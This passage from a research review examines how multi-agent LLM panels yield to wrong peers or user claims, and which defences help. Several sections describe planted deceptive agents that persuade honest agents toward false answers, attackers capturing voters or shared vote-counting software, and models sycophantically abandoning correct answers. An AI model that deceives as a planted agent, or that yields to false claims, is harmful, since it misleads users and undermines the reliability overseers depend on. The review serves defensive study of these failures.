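| In the user's message | 75.8% | 5.3% | 13.3% |
| As the model's own earlier replies | 97.8% | 24.5% | 34.8% |
| As the output of a tool | 97.8% | 44.3% | 55.3% |

One dissenter who gave reasons cut the rate at which the model yielded to wrong peers by 54 to 73 percentage points. A dissenter who only stated the right answer had most of the same effect, so the reduction came mainly from having someone else name that answer. Replacing a wrong peer with a dissenter both removes a bad argument and adds a good one, but the added dissenter seems to account for much of the effect. When the user's message contained answers from three wrong peers and one dissenter, the model yielded only 20.8% of the time.

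Kumarappan and Mujoo calculated these rates from the model's internal state at layer 25, not from its written answers. They counted a question as lost when that state was closer to the pattern for the wrong answer than to the pattern for the right one. They used only questions that the model answered confidently without pressure. A dissenter might help less on harder questions.

Debate software has to put the other agents' messages somewhere in an agent's input, and where it puts them affects how often the agent yields. In a separate test with four peers, three wrong and one right, Llama yielded 12.8% of the time when their messages were in the user's turn and 60.3% when they appeared as its own earlier replies. Wrong peers had to be unanimous to have much effect from the user's turn, but a majority was enough when their messages appeared as Llama's replies.

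Soffer and colleagues found no such general protection. They added a correct ally to their experiment and varied whether the ally and the wrong majority belonged to the model's own group. The table averages the results over three kinds of group: AI or human, model family, and an arbitrary "blue" or "green" team. With no ally or group labels, the models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time.

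| Wrong majority | No ally | Ally from the majority's group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| Other group | 7.6% | 8.3% | 5.2% |

An ally from the same group as the majority made almost no difference, but an ally from the other group strengthened whatever effect the majority's label already had. So when the model's own group was wrong, a correct outsider made the model more likely to agree with it.

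The designs differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Kumarappan and Mujoo's dissenter faced two or three opponents, whereas Soffer and colleagues' ally faced six or seven. Kumarappan and Mujoo's single model had a baseline yield rate of at least 76%, while Soffer and colleagues' 12 models averaged 13.3%, which left little yielding for an ally to prevent. The group labels in the latter study also gave the models a reason to discount the ally regardless of its answer. When the models in that study could reason before answering, the baseline fell to 6.7%, the outsider's harmful effect disappeared, and an ally from the model's own group reduced yielding to a wrong outside majority.

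Panels of three or five agents are closer in size to Kumarappan and Mujoo's setting, but the dissenter in that setting followed a script and could not change its answer. In a live discussion, the dissenter is the agent that nobody agrees with, and Wynn and colleagues found that such agents were the most likely to give up a right answer. Once the dissenter does so, the other agents lose its protection too. Planted agents do not have this weakness because they can be told never to give way.

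### Showing the count, the names and the earlier answers

Some panels show the agents the current vote count. Kumarappan and Mujoo tested the effect of a count by giving Llama-3.1-8B three unattributed arguments for a wrong answer, followed by different closing lines.

| Closing line | Yield rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.8% |
| Another AI model gave this answer | 40.3% |
| 100 out of 100 sources gave it | 64.8% |
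| 2 out of 3 sources gave it | 66.0% |
| 3 out of 3 sources gave it | 82.3% |

The accurate count was the most persuasive. It more than doubled the yield rate, even though the model could have done the count itself. A larger but implausible count had less effect. The tally here was fixed. A running tally would repeat the count in every round, so an early lead for a wrong answer could sway more agents and grow.

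Stating agreement openly may also end a discussion early. Under the consensus rules of Kaesberg and colleagues, each agent said whether it agreed with the previous message, and the groups settled after 1.4 rounds on average. The voting groups took 3.4 rounds, but they could not vote before the third, so the comparison exaggerates the difference.

Naming the models behind the arguments made little difference. Llama yielded 75.8% of the time when its three peers were named as Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, and 81.0% when they were anonymous. Labels that suggest authority matter more. In one test, Soffer and colleagues described the wrong majority as "safety-aligned", and the models followed it 19.6% of the time, compared with 6.2% when it was described as not safety-aligned. A persona's title could work the same way, so an answer signed "toxicologist" might persuade the family doctor more than the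 same answer unsigned.

Stated confidence is a poor way for an agent to decide which other agents to believe. Before discussion, Bertalanič and Fortuna's Qwen agents rated their confidence at an average of 99.1 out of 100 when they were right and 97.6 when they were wrong.

Whether an agent can see its own earlier answer may matter more than any of these labels. Ni and Zou found that Qwen3.5-4B gave in to three unanimous peers on 8% of questions when it could see that answer, and on 89% when they replaced the answer with a note that the agent had submitted one.

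## How much can one planted voter change?

Suppose seven agents vote independently on a question with two possible answers, and each is wrong 30% of the time. The panel is wrong if at least four of them are, which happens 12.6% of the time. If someone takes over one seat and always votes for the wrong answer, only three of the six honest voters need to be wrong, and the panel is wrong 25.6% of the time.

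The planted vote matters only when the other six voters split three to three, which happens on 18.5% of questions. An honest seventh voter would have settled 70% of those ties correctly, so the planted voter lowers the panel's accuracy by 0.7 × 18.5 = 13.0 percentage points. This loss grows quickly with the number of planted voters and with the error rate of the honest ones.

| Error rate of each honest voter | None planted | One of seven | Two of seven | Three of seven |
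|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% | 1.6% | 8.1% | 34.4% |
| 30% | 12.6% | 25.6% | 47.2% | 76.0% |
| 40% | 29.0% | 45.6% | 66.3% | 87.0% |

In the first two rows, a panel with one planted voter is still wrong less often than a single honest model, but in the third row it is wrong more often. A planted voter does more harm in a small panel. With three voters who are each wrong 30% of the time, replacing one with a planted voter raises the panel's error rate from 21.6% to 51%.

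Correlated errors among the honest voters reduce the damage a planted voter can do, because they make close votes rarer. If the honest voters always fail on the same questions, one planted voter changes nothing, but the panel is also no more accurate than a single honest voter.

### More seats to attack

A single model under an attacker's control gives the attacker's answer every time, so a panel with one controlled voter is much safer than a controlled single model. But a panel gives the attacker more models to target. If an attacker has an independent 5% chance of gaining control of each voter, the chance of controlling at least one of seven is about 30%.

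The panel is still wrong less often than a single model. With the risk of capture included, a single model or any one voter is wrong 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 33.5% of the time. A majority of seven such voters is wrong 17.6% of the time.

This result depends on the attacker having to capture the voters one by one. Seven personas on one model share a supplier, the software that writes their prompts and the program that counts their votes, and control of any of these could be enough to decide the vote. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the number of captured agents can also grow while a system runs. Classical methods for tolerating faulty computers assume a fixed, known number of faults.

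### When the planted agent can speak

A planted agent controls one vote when ballots are independent, but in a discussion it can win others. In *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), ten agents with personas, all running on the same model, discussed a factual question for 16 rounds. A planted agent kept asserting one plausible false answer, and the honest agents received no warning. After every round, the researchers privately asked each honest agent for its answer. They did not count votes, but these private answers are close to what a secret ballot would record.

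Across six models and three sets of questions, 0.6% of honest agents ended with the false answer when there was no planted agent. One planted agent raised this to 44.8%, and three raised it to 60.5%. Almost no honest agent gave the false answer before the discussion, so with one planted agent, an immediate vote would have given it about one ballot in ten. A vote after the discussion would have given it about five in ten on average. Both counts include the planted agent's own ballot. These averages are not enough to determine how often the false answer would have won, because that depends on whether the honest agents who adopted it were concentrated in the same discussions.

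Having more honest agents helped little. An honest agent talking alone with the planted one ended with the false answer 45.6% of the time, compared with 39.3% for honest agents in the group of ten on the same questions. The difference was not statistically significant, even though the planted agent wrote half the messages in the pair and only a tenth in the group.

One reason may be that converted agents helped convert the rest. With three planted agents, an honest agent's chance of adopting the false answer in a given round was 9% if no other honest agent held it and 66% if at least five did. Part of this rise could come from differences between the questions, since more agents would adopt a more believable false answer even if they never influenced each other.

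The transcripts hid much of the planted agents' influence. With three planted agents, honest agents privately gave the false answer after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it in only 19.7% of their messages. Models also abandoned answers they had gotten right beforehand. On one set of questions, HY3 and GPT-OSS-120B each answered 85% correctly at first, but HY3 then abandoned 25% of those correct answers and GPT-OSS-120B abandoned 80%.

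Many of the questions were about obscure facts, such as a painter's birthplace, which an agent cannot work out for itself. Deferring to a confident peer is more reasonable on such questions than on a mathematics problem. Agents were also told to draw on the discussion when they answered privately. Asking for their own view instead lowered the share of false answers only from 58.8% to 53.1%.

An agent that is merely mistaken seems to do less harm than one told to mislead. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, five agents debated questions about ambiguous sentences and then voted. Misinforming one of the five lowered accuracy by 0 to 3.4 points, depending on the model, and misinforming all five lowered it by 16 to 21.5. The misinformed agents had no instruction to mislead anyone, so the others could perhaps persuade them to change their answers.

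In *When collaboration fails* (*Scientific Reports*, 2026), Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues studied planted agents that rely on persuasion. In their debates, one such agent lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40% and raised agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Adding agents or rounds did not reliably help, which is consistent with the small benefit of group size that Huang and colleagues found. Letting the planted agent retrieve documents could increase the harm, because even poor documents made its flawed arguments look better supported.

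A planted agent can also prevent a decision. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), eight honest agents with no stake in the outcome tried to reach consensus alongside one to four planted ones. The planted agents mostly stopped the group from agreeing and rarely steered it to a corrupted value, though groups with no planted agents also often failed to agree. One agent cannot block a majority vote in this way. If a panel must be unanimous to approve a medical leaflet, a single planted agent can block every correct leaflet but cannot get a wrong one approved.

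### When a model merges the answers

Some systems replace the vote with a final model that reads the other agents' answers and writes its own. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, planted a deceptive agent in one such system, made up of seven models without personas. Three models answer first, three more read those answers and write new ones, and the seventh merges the new answers.

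| Test | Final model alone | All agents honest | One deceptive agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions, win rate against a GPT-4 model | 38.1% | 49.2% | 37.9% |
| Reading comprehension, accuracy | 37.9% | 92.8% | 44.3% |

On open questions, one deceptive agent out of seven erased the whole benefit of using a group. The drop on reading comprehension was larger, but that test made deception unusually easy because the final model, Mixtral-8x22B, never saw the passage and each of the other agents saw only part of it. When all six advisers had the full passage and Llama-3.1-70B wrote the final answer, one deceptive agent lowered accuracy from 97.4% to 87.8%.

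The honest advisers in the reading test had been given the correct answer, so a simple vote among the last three would normally have favoured it two to one. Merging gave the deceptive agent more influence than a vote would have, because the final model could find that agent's argument more convincing than the other two.

Wolf and colleagues also tried to limit that influence. One defence ran the final model on different subsets of the last three answers and took a majority vote over the results. In the reading test, this raised accuracy from 44% to 61%. Three answers have seven non-empty subsets, and the deceptive answer is in four of them, which may explain why the vote did not help more. Sorting the answers into two groups by similarity and discarding the smaller group worked better, reaching 82%. That method assumes the smaller group is wrong, so it would also discard the answer of a lone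 honest adviser.

### How early votes can start a cascade

A planted agent may not need to argue if the others can see its vote. Suppose the same seven agents vote in turn, and each sees the earlier votes. An honest agent's own judgement is right 70% of the time, and it assumes each earlier vote is as reliable as its own judgement. It follows its own judgement until one answer leads by two votes, then votes for that answer because the lead outweighs its own judgement. From then on, the votes add no information, which economists call an information cascade.

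With seven honest agents, the majority is wrong 16.6% of the time when they vote in turn and 12.6% when they vote independently. A planted agent that votes last raises the error rate for voting in turn to 21.8%. One that votes first raises it to 42.7%, an increase about five times as large, because one mistake by the second agent then puts the wrong answer two votes ahead.

Real agents do not follow such a strict rule, but they do respond to running totals. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave agents personas made up of demographic details and favourite genres. Each agent picked four titles from a list of 48 new songs, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. In some runs, the agents saw how many recommendations each song had received so far. The task had no correct answer, and none of the agents was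 planted.

In a run of 720 agents, a song's share of the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted its later popularity better than its popularity among agents who saw no totals did. This was true for all 13 models when the list was sorted by popularity, and for 12 of the 13 when the songs were in random order. Parallel runs of the same model also produced different hits.

Hashemi and colleagues based their experiment on an earlier one with people, in which popularity moved back towards the songs' independent appeal in 15 of 16 runs. The models showed almost no such correction on average when the list was sorted by popularity. The comparison is rough because the people heard music by unknown bands, whereas the models read lyrics. More capable models generally stayed closer to their independent choices, and GPT-5 came close to the human result.

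The study's task has no correct answer, so its results can't show how often a cascade ends in error. A panel of seven is also much smaller than these populations, so a cascade has less time to build, but each early vote is a larger share of the total. There is some evidence that order also matters on tasks with correct answers. In *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems*, the number and order of the agents strongly affected whether a team leader accepted a misleading adviser's solution.

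### Limiting the pull of a bad judge

Statisticians have long studied how to combine measurements when some of them may be corrupt. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, applied their methods to panels of models that score answers on several qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness. Such panels usually report the mean, which a single extreme score can shift. Acharya and colleagues replaced it with the geometric median, the point z with the smallest total distance to the judges' scores yᵢ:

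ŷ = the z that minimises Σ ‖z − yᵢ‖.

Suppose two judges give a leaflet 1 for accuracy and 4 for clarity, and a planted judge gives it 5 for both. The mean is 2.3 for accuracy and 4.3 for clarity. The geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' scores, stays at 1 and 4, because any move towards the planted judge's scores shortens one distance and lengthens two. A judge's influence on the geometric median doesn't grow as its scores get more extreme.

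The method tolerates any share of bad judges below one half, which means one in three or three in seven. More exactly, if a share α of the judges is bad and the rest are all within a distance r of the true scores, the geometric median is within

r(1 − α)/√(1 − 2α)

of them. For one bad judge in three, this is 1.15r. As α approaches one half, the bound grows without limit.

Acharya and colleagues tested committees of three different models, without personas, by replacing each judge's scores with random extremes 30% of the time. On a set of human ratings, the geometric median had a typical error of 1.18 points, 19% lower than the mean of the same scores, at about 1.45. A much larger single judge, corrupted at the same rate, had an error of 1.55. Without corruption, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4% higher than the mean's. The researchers also report gains of several hundredfold,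 but only when the false scores could lie far outside the rating scale. A simple range check would reject most of those scores.

The test corrupted judges artificially and at random, so it did not include a planted judge with a consistent aim. The 19% gain also does not carry over to a panel that votes, because with two options, coded 0 and 1, the geometric median is the same as the majority vote. Tolerating a bad judge means limiting the damage, but that limit may still be large. The panel of seven at the start of this section already has this protection, and one planted voter still doubled its error rate.

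### When the bad judges are the majority

Robust aggregation relies on honest judges outnumbering bad ones. When a text misleads most voters at once, as the false peer labels did to five of Hu and Qu's six models, the misled voters form the cluster and the method treats the remaining honest one as the outlier. If two of the three leaflet judges believe the user's 8 grams and give full marks for accuracy, the geometric median moves to their score.

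No formula can fix this from the scores alone, because a corrupted majority can produce the same scores that an honest majority would if a different answer were true.

Correlation between judges weakens the guarantee even before a majority fails. Acharya and colleagues found that their judges tended to be accurate or inaccurate on the same items, with a correlation of about 0.5, so three judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. They extended their proof to correlated judges, but with so few effective judges it guarantees nothing, because its lower limit on the probability of staying within the bound is negative.

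## Which changes make a panel harder to sway, and would they help a single model as much?

Remedies can change what the voters read, how they discuss the user's claim, or how their votes are counted. Changes to what the voters read can also be applied to a single model. Changes to the discussion need several agents, but some changes to the count would also work on several samples from one model.

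### Before the voters read the claim

Adding a voter to a panel doesn't change how likely the others are to yield, and the new voter reads the same persuasive message. A single edit to that message can make every voter less likely to yield.

A simple edit is to turn the user's assertion into a question, so that "I am convinced that 8 grams of paracetamol a day is safe" becomes "Is 8 grams of paracetamol a day safe?" Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, tested this on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each answering alone. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable topics, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds, and ten matching assertions for each question. Two models graded the replies from 0 to 15 for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults. Replies to assertions scored higher than replies to questions, which scored close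 to zero, and the scores rose as the user sounded more certain.

The researchers then compared four ways of handling an assertion. The estimates below are on a log-odds scale, where a lower number means less sycophancy.

| How the model handled the assertion | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Responded as usual | 1.13 |
| Responded under an instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| Restated it as a question, then answered | 0.16 |
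| Answered a question that another model had made from it | −0.55 |

Having a separate model do the rewriting worked best, perhaps because the answering model never sees the assertion. This requires one extra call. Restating the assertion within the same reply adds only a few words, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell*, a web article on the study, suggests that developers tell models to do this in their standing prompts. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped much less than either method, and less than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

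The rewritten paracetamol question still contains the figure of 8 grams. Some voters might still accept it, because Hu and Qu found in their experiment without speakers that a wrong answer in the prompt can sway a model even when it isn't attributed to anyone. Asking "How much paracetamol can a healthy adult take in a day?" would remove the figure, but that goes further than any rewrite Dubois and colleagues tried. Their topics also had no correct answers, so they showed that rewriting makes replies less flattering and less agreeable, but not whether it makes them more accurate.

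Self-blinding removes the information about who holds which view. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 to choose a side in 60 disputes, such as one between flatmates over when to wash up. The models read both sides' accounts in full. The researchers swapped which account was labelled "my side" and averaged over the order of the accounts to isolate the label's effect on the verdict.

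The label shifted the log-odds of siding with a position by an average of 9.3 in GPT-4.1 and 16.1 in Qwen. A shift of 5 is enough to turn an even chance into near certainty. Both models remained significantly biased towards the user when told to ignore the label or to imagine not knowing it. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic biased it against the user instead.

Christian and Mazor then showed each model the verdict of a fresh copy of itself, which had read the same accounts labelled "Person D" and "Person Q". GPT-4.1 adopted the copy's verdict 79% of the time and Qwen 85%, which removed most of the sycophancy. Some remained because both models adopted the copy's verdict more often when it favoured the user. For GPT-4.1, the rate was 83% when the verdict favoured the user and 76% when it favoured the other party.

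That remaining bias arises because a model that knows the user's side gives the final answer. Returning the copy's verdict directly would remove the bias, because the copy doesn't know the user's side. A panel should likewise give every voter the redacted message. Showing all the voters one blinded verdict would replace the user's claim with another shared cue, which they would probably follow even when it was wrong.

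The voter must not see the unredacted text. In a companion test on decisions about people of different races and genders, models saw the original text, then a redacted version, and were told to answer as if they had seen only the redacted one. Their answers were further from the truly blinded ones than when they received no such instruction. Models are also unreliable at redacting text themselves. When Christian and Mazor gave them a tool for consulting a copy of themselves, they rarely used it on the disputes and often left out information the copy needed. The researchers therefore wrote the blinded prompts for the main test.

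Blinding voters to the user's opinion discards useful information when the user knows something. Suppose users are right 90% of the time about the doses they mention, and each voter is right 70% of the time without hearing from them. A panel of five blinded voters who err independently is right 83.7% of the time, so it would be right more often if it believed the user. A rewriter may also delete evidence along with the opinion. Given "I'm sure it's 4 grams, because the leaflet in the box says so", it might remove the leaflet, which is a reason to believe the user, along with "I'm sure", which is only a social cue. Dubois and colleagues warn that automatic rewriting could change what a user meant, particularly on medical and mental health questions.

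### During discussion

Agents that discuss a user's claim could give less weight to peers who tend to agree with users. *Too Polite to Disagree* (Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six Qwen and Llama models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, without personas. A user asserted a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, and each model judged the assertion correct or incorrect. The models then read each other's verdicts and could revise their own over several rounds. In the main condition, they also saw a label for each peer, from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic", based on how often that peer had endorsed wrong assertions on a separate set of 250 questions.

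The best version of the labels raised the accuracy of the final majority by 10.5 percentage points over ordinary discussion, and by about 14 points on 15 new subjects.

The user was wrong every time, so a panel that rejected every assertion would have scored 100%. The prompt that explained the labels also mentioned "the user's incorrect stance", which could have made the agents more suspicious of the user as well as of each other. Randomly assigned labels also reduced sycophancy, though generally by less than the real ones. Without true assertions, the experiment couldn't show whether the agents had become better judges or just more likely to reject what the user said.

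For someone who could hold an immediate vote, the right baseline is independent ballots, not ordinary discussion. Accuracy fell from round to round without labels and rose with them. Part of the 10.5-point gain therefore comes from avoiding the loss that discussion caused, so the gain over independent ballots must be smaller. Discussion with labels also takes five rounds of calls, while independent ballots take one.

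A single model has no peers to discount, but the measurements behind the labels can be used to choose which model to ask. The largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, almost never endorsed a wrong assertion when it answered alone, so anyone who can rank the models by sycophancy can just ask the least sycophantic one. For personas on one model, the equivalent would be to find the least sycophantic persona and sample it repeatedly.

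Hiding who said what is easier, but there is little evidence that it helps. *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (2026) tested a pair of Claude 4 Sonnet agents, one proposing corrections to tables of data and the other criticising them. Replacing their role names with neutral labels made the critic blunter, but accuracy was 89.8% with neutral labels and 91.5% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 50 tasks.

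In *CONSENSAGENT* (Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang, 2025), a specially trained GPT-4o rewrites the question when a debate seems to be going wrong, and the agents continue with the new version. The system checks for agents that stop engaging with each other, swap answers, or adopt another agent's answer with a nearly identical explanation. The final answer depends on the agents' stated confidence and on how consistently they held their answers.

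Pitre and colleagues tested the system on six sets of 100 questions, on topics including mathematics, trivia, family relationships and ethics. The table shows their accuracy figures averaged over the six sets.

| System | Llama 3 | GPT |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| One call, with five worked examples | 41.3% | 66.5% |
| One model revising its answers, then a vote | 45.8% | 65.7% |
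| Debate among three agents, with a judge | 46.5% | 63.7% |
| ConsensAgent with three agents | 54.0% | 68.5% |

ConsensAgent beat ordinary debate and every single-model baseline on average. With GPT agents, though, it led a single model call with worked examples by only two points, and it scored lower than that call on two of the six sets.

Most of the improvement came from rewriting the question. In a group of Llama, Mistral and GPT agents, removing this step lowered average accuracy from 75.5% to 60.0%. The trained rewriter takes only the original question as input, not the debate, so a single model could use it just as easily. Pitre and colleagues never gave the rewritten questions to a single model, so their results cannot show how much of the benefit came from the agents and how much from the better question.

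The rewriter can also hint at an answer, because it learned from the right answers to similar questions. In one example, the original question was whether it was ethical to put metal pieces into a washing machine. The rewriter changed this to whether the person considered the damage this might cause, and whether the action reflects negligence. The hint helped because the expected answer was "unethical", but a hint toward the wrong answer would reach every voter at once.

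Pitre and colleagues report that sycophancy, measured as how often agents copied each other, fell by 7 to 30%. No user pressed a false claim in their tests. Debates also ended sooner after the rewriting, so agents had fewer chances to copy.

### At the count

Changes to how votes are counted work best on votes cast before any discussion. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from seven providers, without personas, judge whether pieces of computer code were correct. After the models read each other's verdicts and reasons for one round, the share of unanimous votes rose from 39.5% to 95.2% on the 291 pieces for which all seven gave usable verdicts throughout, but accuracy changed by less than one point.

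Shu also replaced one judge's vote on each piece of code with the result of running part of a test suite. This can change the decision only when the vote is four to three. Before discussion, it changed 8 of 2,037 decisions, all from wrong to right. After one round of discussion, it changed none. By the last round, the judges were unanimous on every wrong decision, although they had originally been split on about two thirds of them.

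Asking the judges to look again, without any input from peers, produced 79.6% of the rise in unanimity. The first ballots are therefore better for identifying doubtful cases. Across all 600 pieces of code, the first majority was right 65.3% of the time when the vote was four to three, and 85.5% of the time otherwise. Repeated samples from one model can also split, so a single model's splits could flag doubtful cases too, though probably less reliably if the model repeats its errors.

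A more ambitious change is to compare the reasons behind rival answers instead of counting the answers. Yang and colleagues' auditing system divides each agent's reasoning into steps, merges steps that mean the same thing, and arranges the result as a tree. Wherever the tree forks, an auditor model reads the shared steps so far and the next few steps on each branch, then picks the better-supported branch. If five agents make the same mistake, it appears as only one branch. Yang and colleagues trained the auditor on forks where one branch led to the right answer, and balanced these examples so that the auditor could not succeed by choosing the more popular branch.

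They tested it with small Llama and Qwen models on three sets of mathematics problems and a test of academic knowledge.

| System | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One model, one reasoned answer | 48.6% |
| One model, repeated sampling | 53.2% |
| Debate, then majority vote | 56.3% |
| Debate, then a judge model chooses | 55.9% |
| Debate, then auditing | 59.9% |

On school mathematics problems where the majority was wrong but a minority was right, the auditor recovered the right answer 65% of the time, compared with 7% for a judge that read the full arguments. When the majority was right, the auditor kept its answer 97% of the time. It used about 45% fewer tokens than the judge because it read only the disputed steps.

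Auditing helps less as the agents improve. With Qwen 7B on school mathematics, it raised accuracy after debate from 93.6% to 94.1%. If every voter has accepted a user's false claim, the tree contains no correct branch for the auditor to choose. Auditing could also weaken a panel's protection against a planted voter, because that voter's reasoning might persuade the auditor, as happened with the final model in Wolf and colleagues' experiments.

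The method doesn't require different agents, because several samples from one model also contain rival lines of reasoning. However, Yang and colleagues only counted votes in their repeated-sampling baseline and did not audit the reasoning.

Another idea is to distrust votes that changed after a shared message. The closest test is *Minority Sentinel*, in which three models with personas answered 1,754 questions, debated for two rounds and voted. The vote split two to one on 686 questions, and the minority was right on about a quarter of those. A small statistical classifier then decided when to overturn the majority. Its 22 inputs included how many agents had changed their answers, how many in the majority had switched from the minority's answer, and how many had switched without giving a substantive reason.

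About 81% of the classifier's reversals were right, and accuracy rose on all six datasets. A language model that read the whole debate lowered accuracy, because only 43% of its reversals were right. The classifier's advantage may be somewhat overstated, since the researchers chose its cut-off for each dataset to maximise the gain on their own data. Besides changed votes, the classifier used other information, including GPT-4o's ratings of the arguments, so the result does not show that discounting changed votes would work alone.

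The result depends on how such a rule treats changed votes. Suppose four of five voters first say 4 grams and the fifth says 8, then three of the four switch to 8 after reading a message. The vote is now four to one for 8 grams. If the three changed votes count half, 8 grams still wins by 2.5 to 1. Ignoring them produces a tie. Only restoring the original ballots brings back the four-to-one majority for 4 grams.

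Restoring the votes cast before the peers' message would have undone the damage that message did to Hu and Qu's panel, whereas follow-up prompts recovered only some of one model's verdicts. But the rule also cancels every change made in response to a good argument. It also doesn't counter a claim that was in the question from the start, unless the voters first answer a version without the claim. A single model can do the same by answering once without the claim and once with it.

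Cost-based thresholds and robust averages offer less protection here, because most voters may have accepted the same claim.

### With the same number of calls

No remedy here has a published test on both a single model and a panel with the same number of calls.

| Remedy | Result with one model | Result with a group |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting assertions as questions | Less sycophancy than an instruction against it | No test |
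| Self-blinding | Much less sycophancy, with some left | No test |
| Peer sycophancy labels | Does not apply | 10.5 points above ordinary discussion |
| ConsensAgent's rewriting | No test | 4.8 to 7.5 points above debate |
| Auditing of reasoning | No test | 3.6 points above a vote after debate |

The group results mostly use debate as the baseline, which makes them look better than they should. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that agents usually did no better with discussion than when they revised their answers alone, so a remedy that improves debate by a few points may only make it as good as a vote without debate.

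When a user makes a false claim, a simple calculation suggests using the first extra model call to rewrite the user's message. For example, each voter might accept the claim 60% of the time, and rewriting might reduce that to 30%. These rates are invented because Dubois and colleagues scored the tone of replies, not how often models accepted false claims.

| What the calls pay for | Calls | Yield rate |
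|---|---|---|
| One answer to the original message | 1 | 60% |
| One rewriting and one answer | 2 | 30% |
| Five votes on the original message | 5 | 68.3% |
| One rewriting and five votes | 6 | 16.3% |

The figures for five votes assume that the voters yield independently. If they all yield on the same questions, the whole improvement comes from the rewriting and none from the vote. The vote may add little even when each voter yields less than half the time without rewriting. In the earlier example of one model under different prompts, a panel of unlimited size prevented only about three errors per hundred answers. A rewriting step that prevented as many would need only two model calls.

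A panel could still gain more from rewriting than a single model does. In the example, rewriting lowers a single answer's yield rate by 30 points and a five-vote panel's by 52, because each voter goes from yielding more than half the time to less than half. The panel gets this extra benefit only if its voters fail on different questions, and five plain samples of one model might work as well as five personas.
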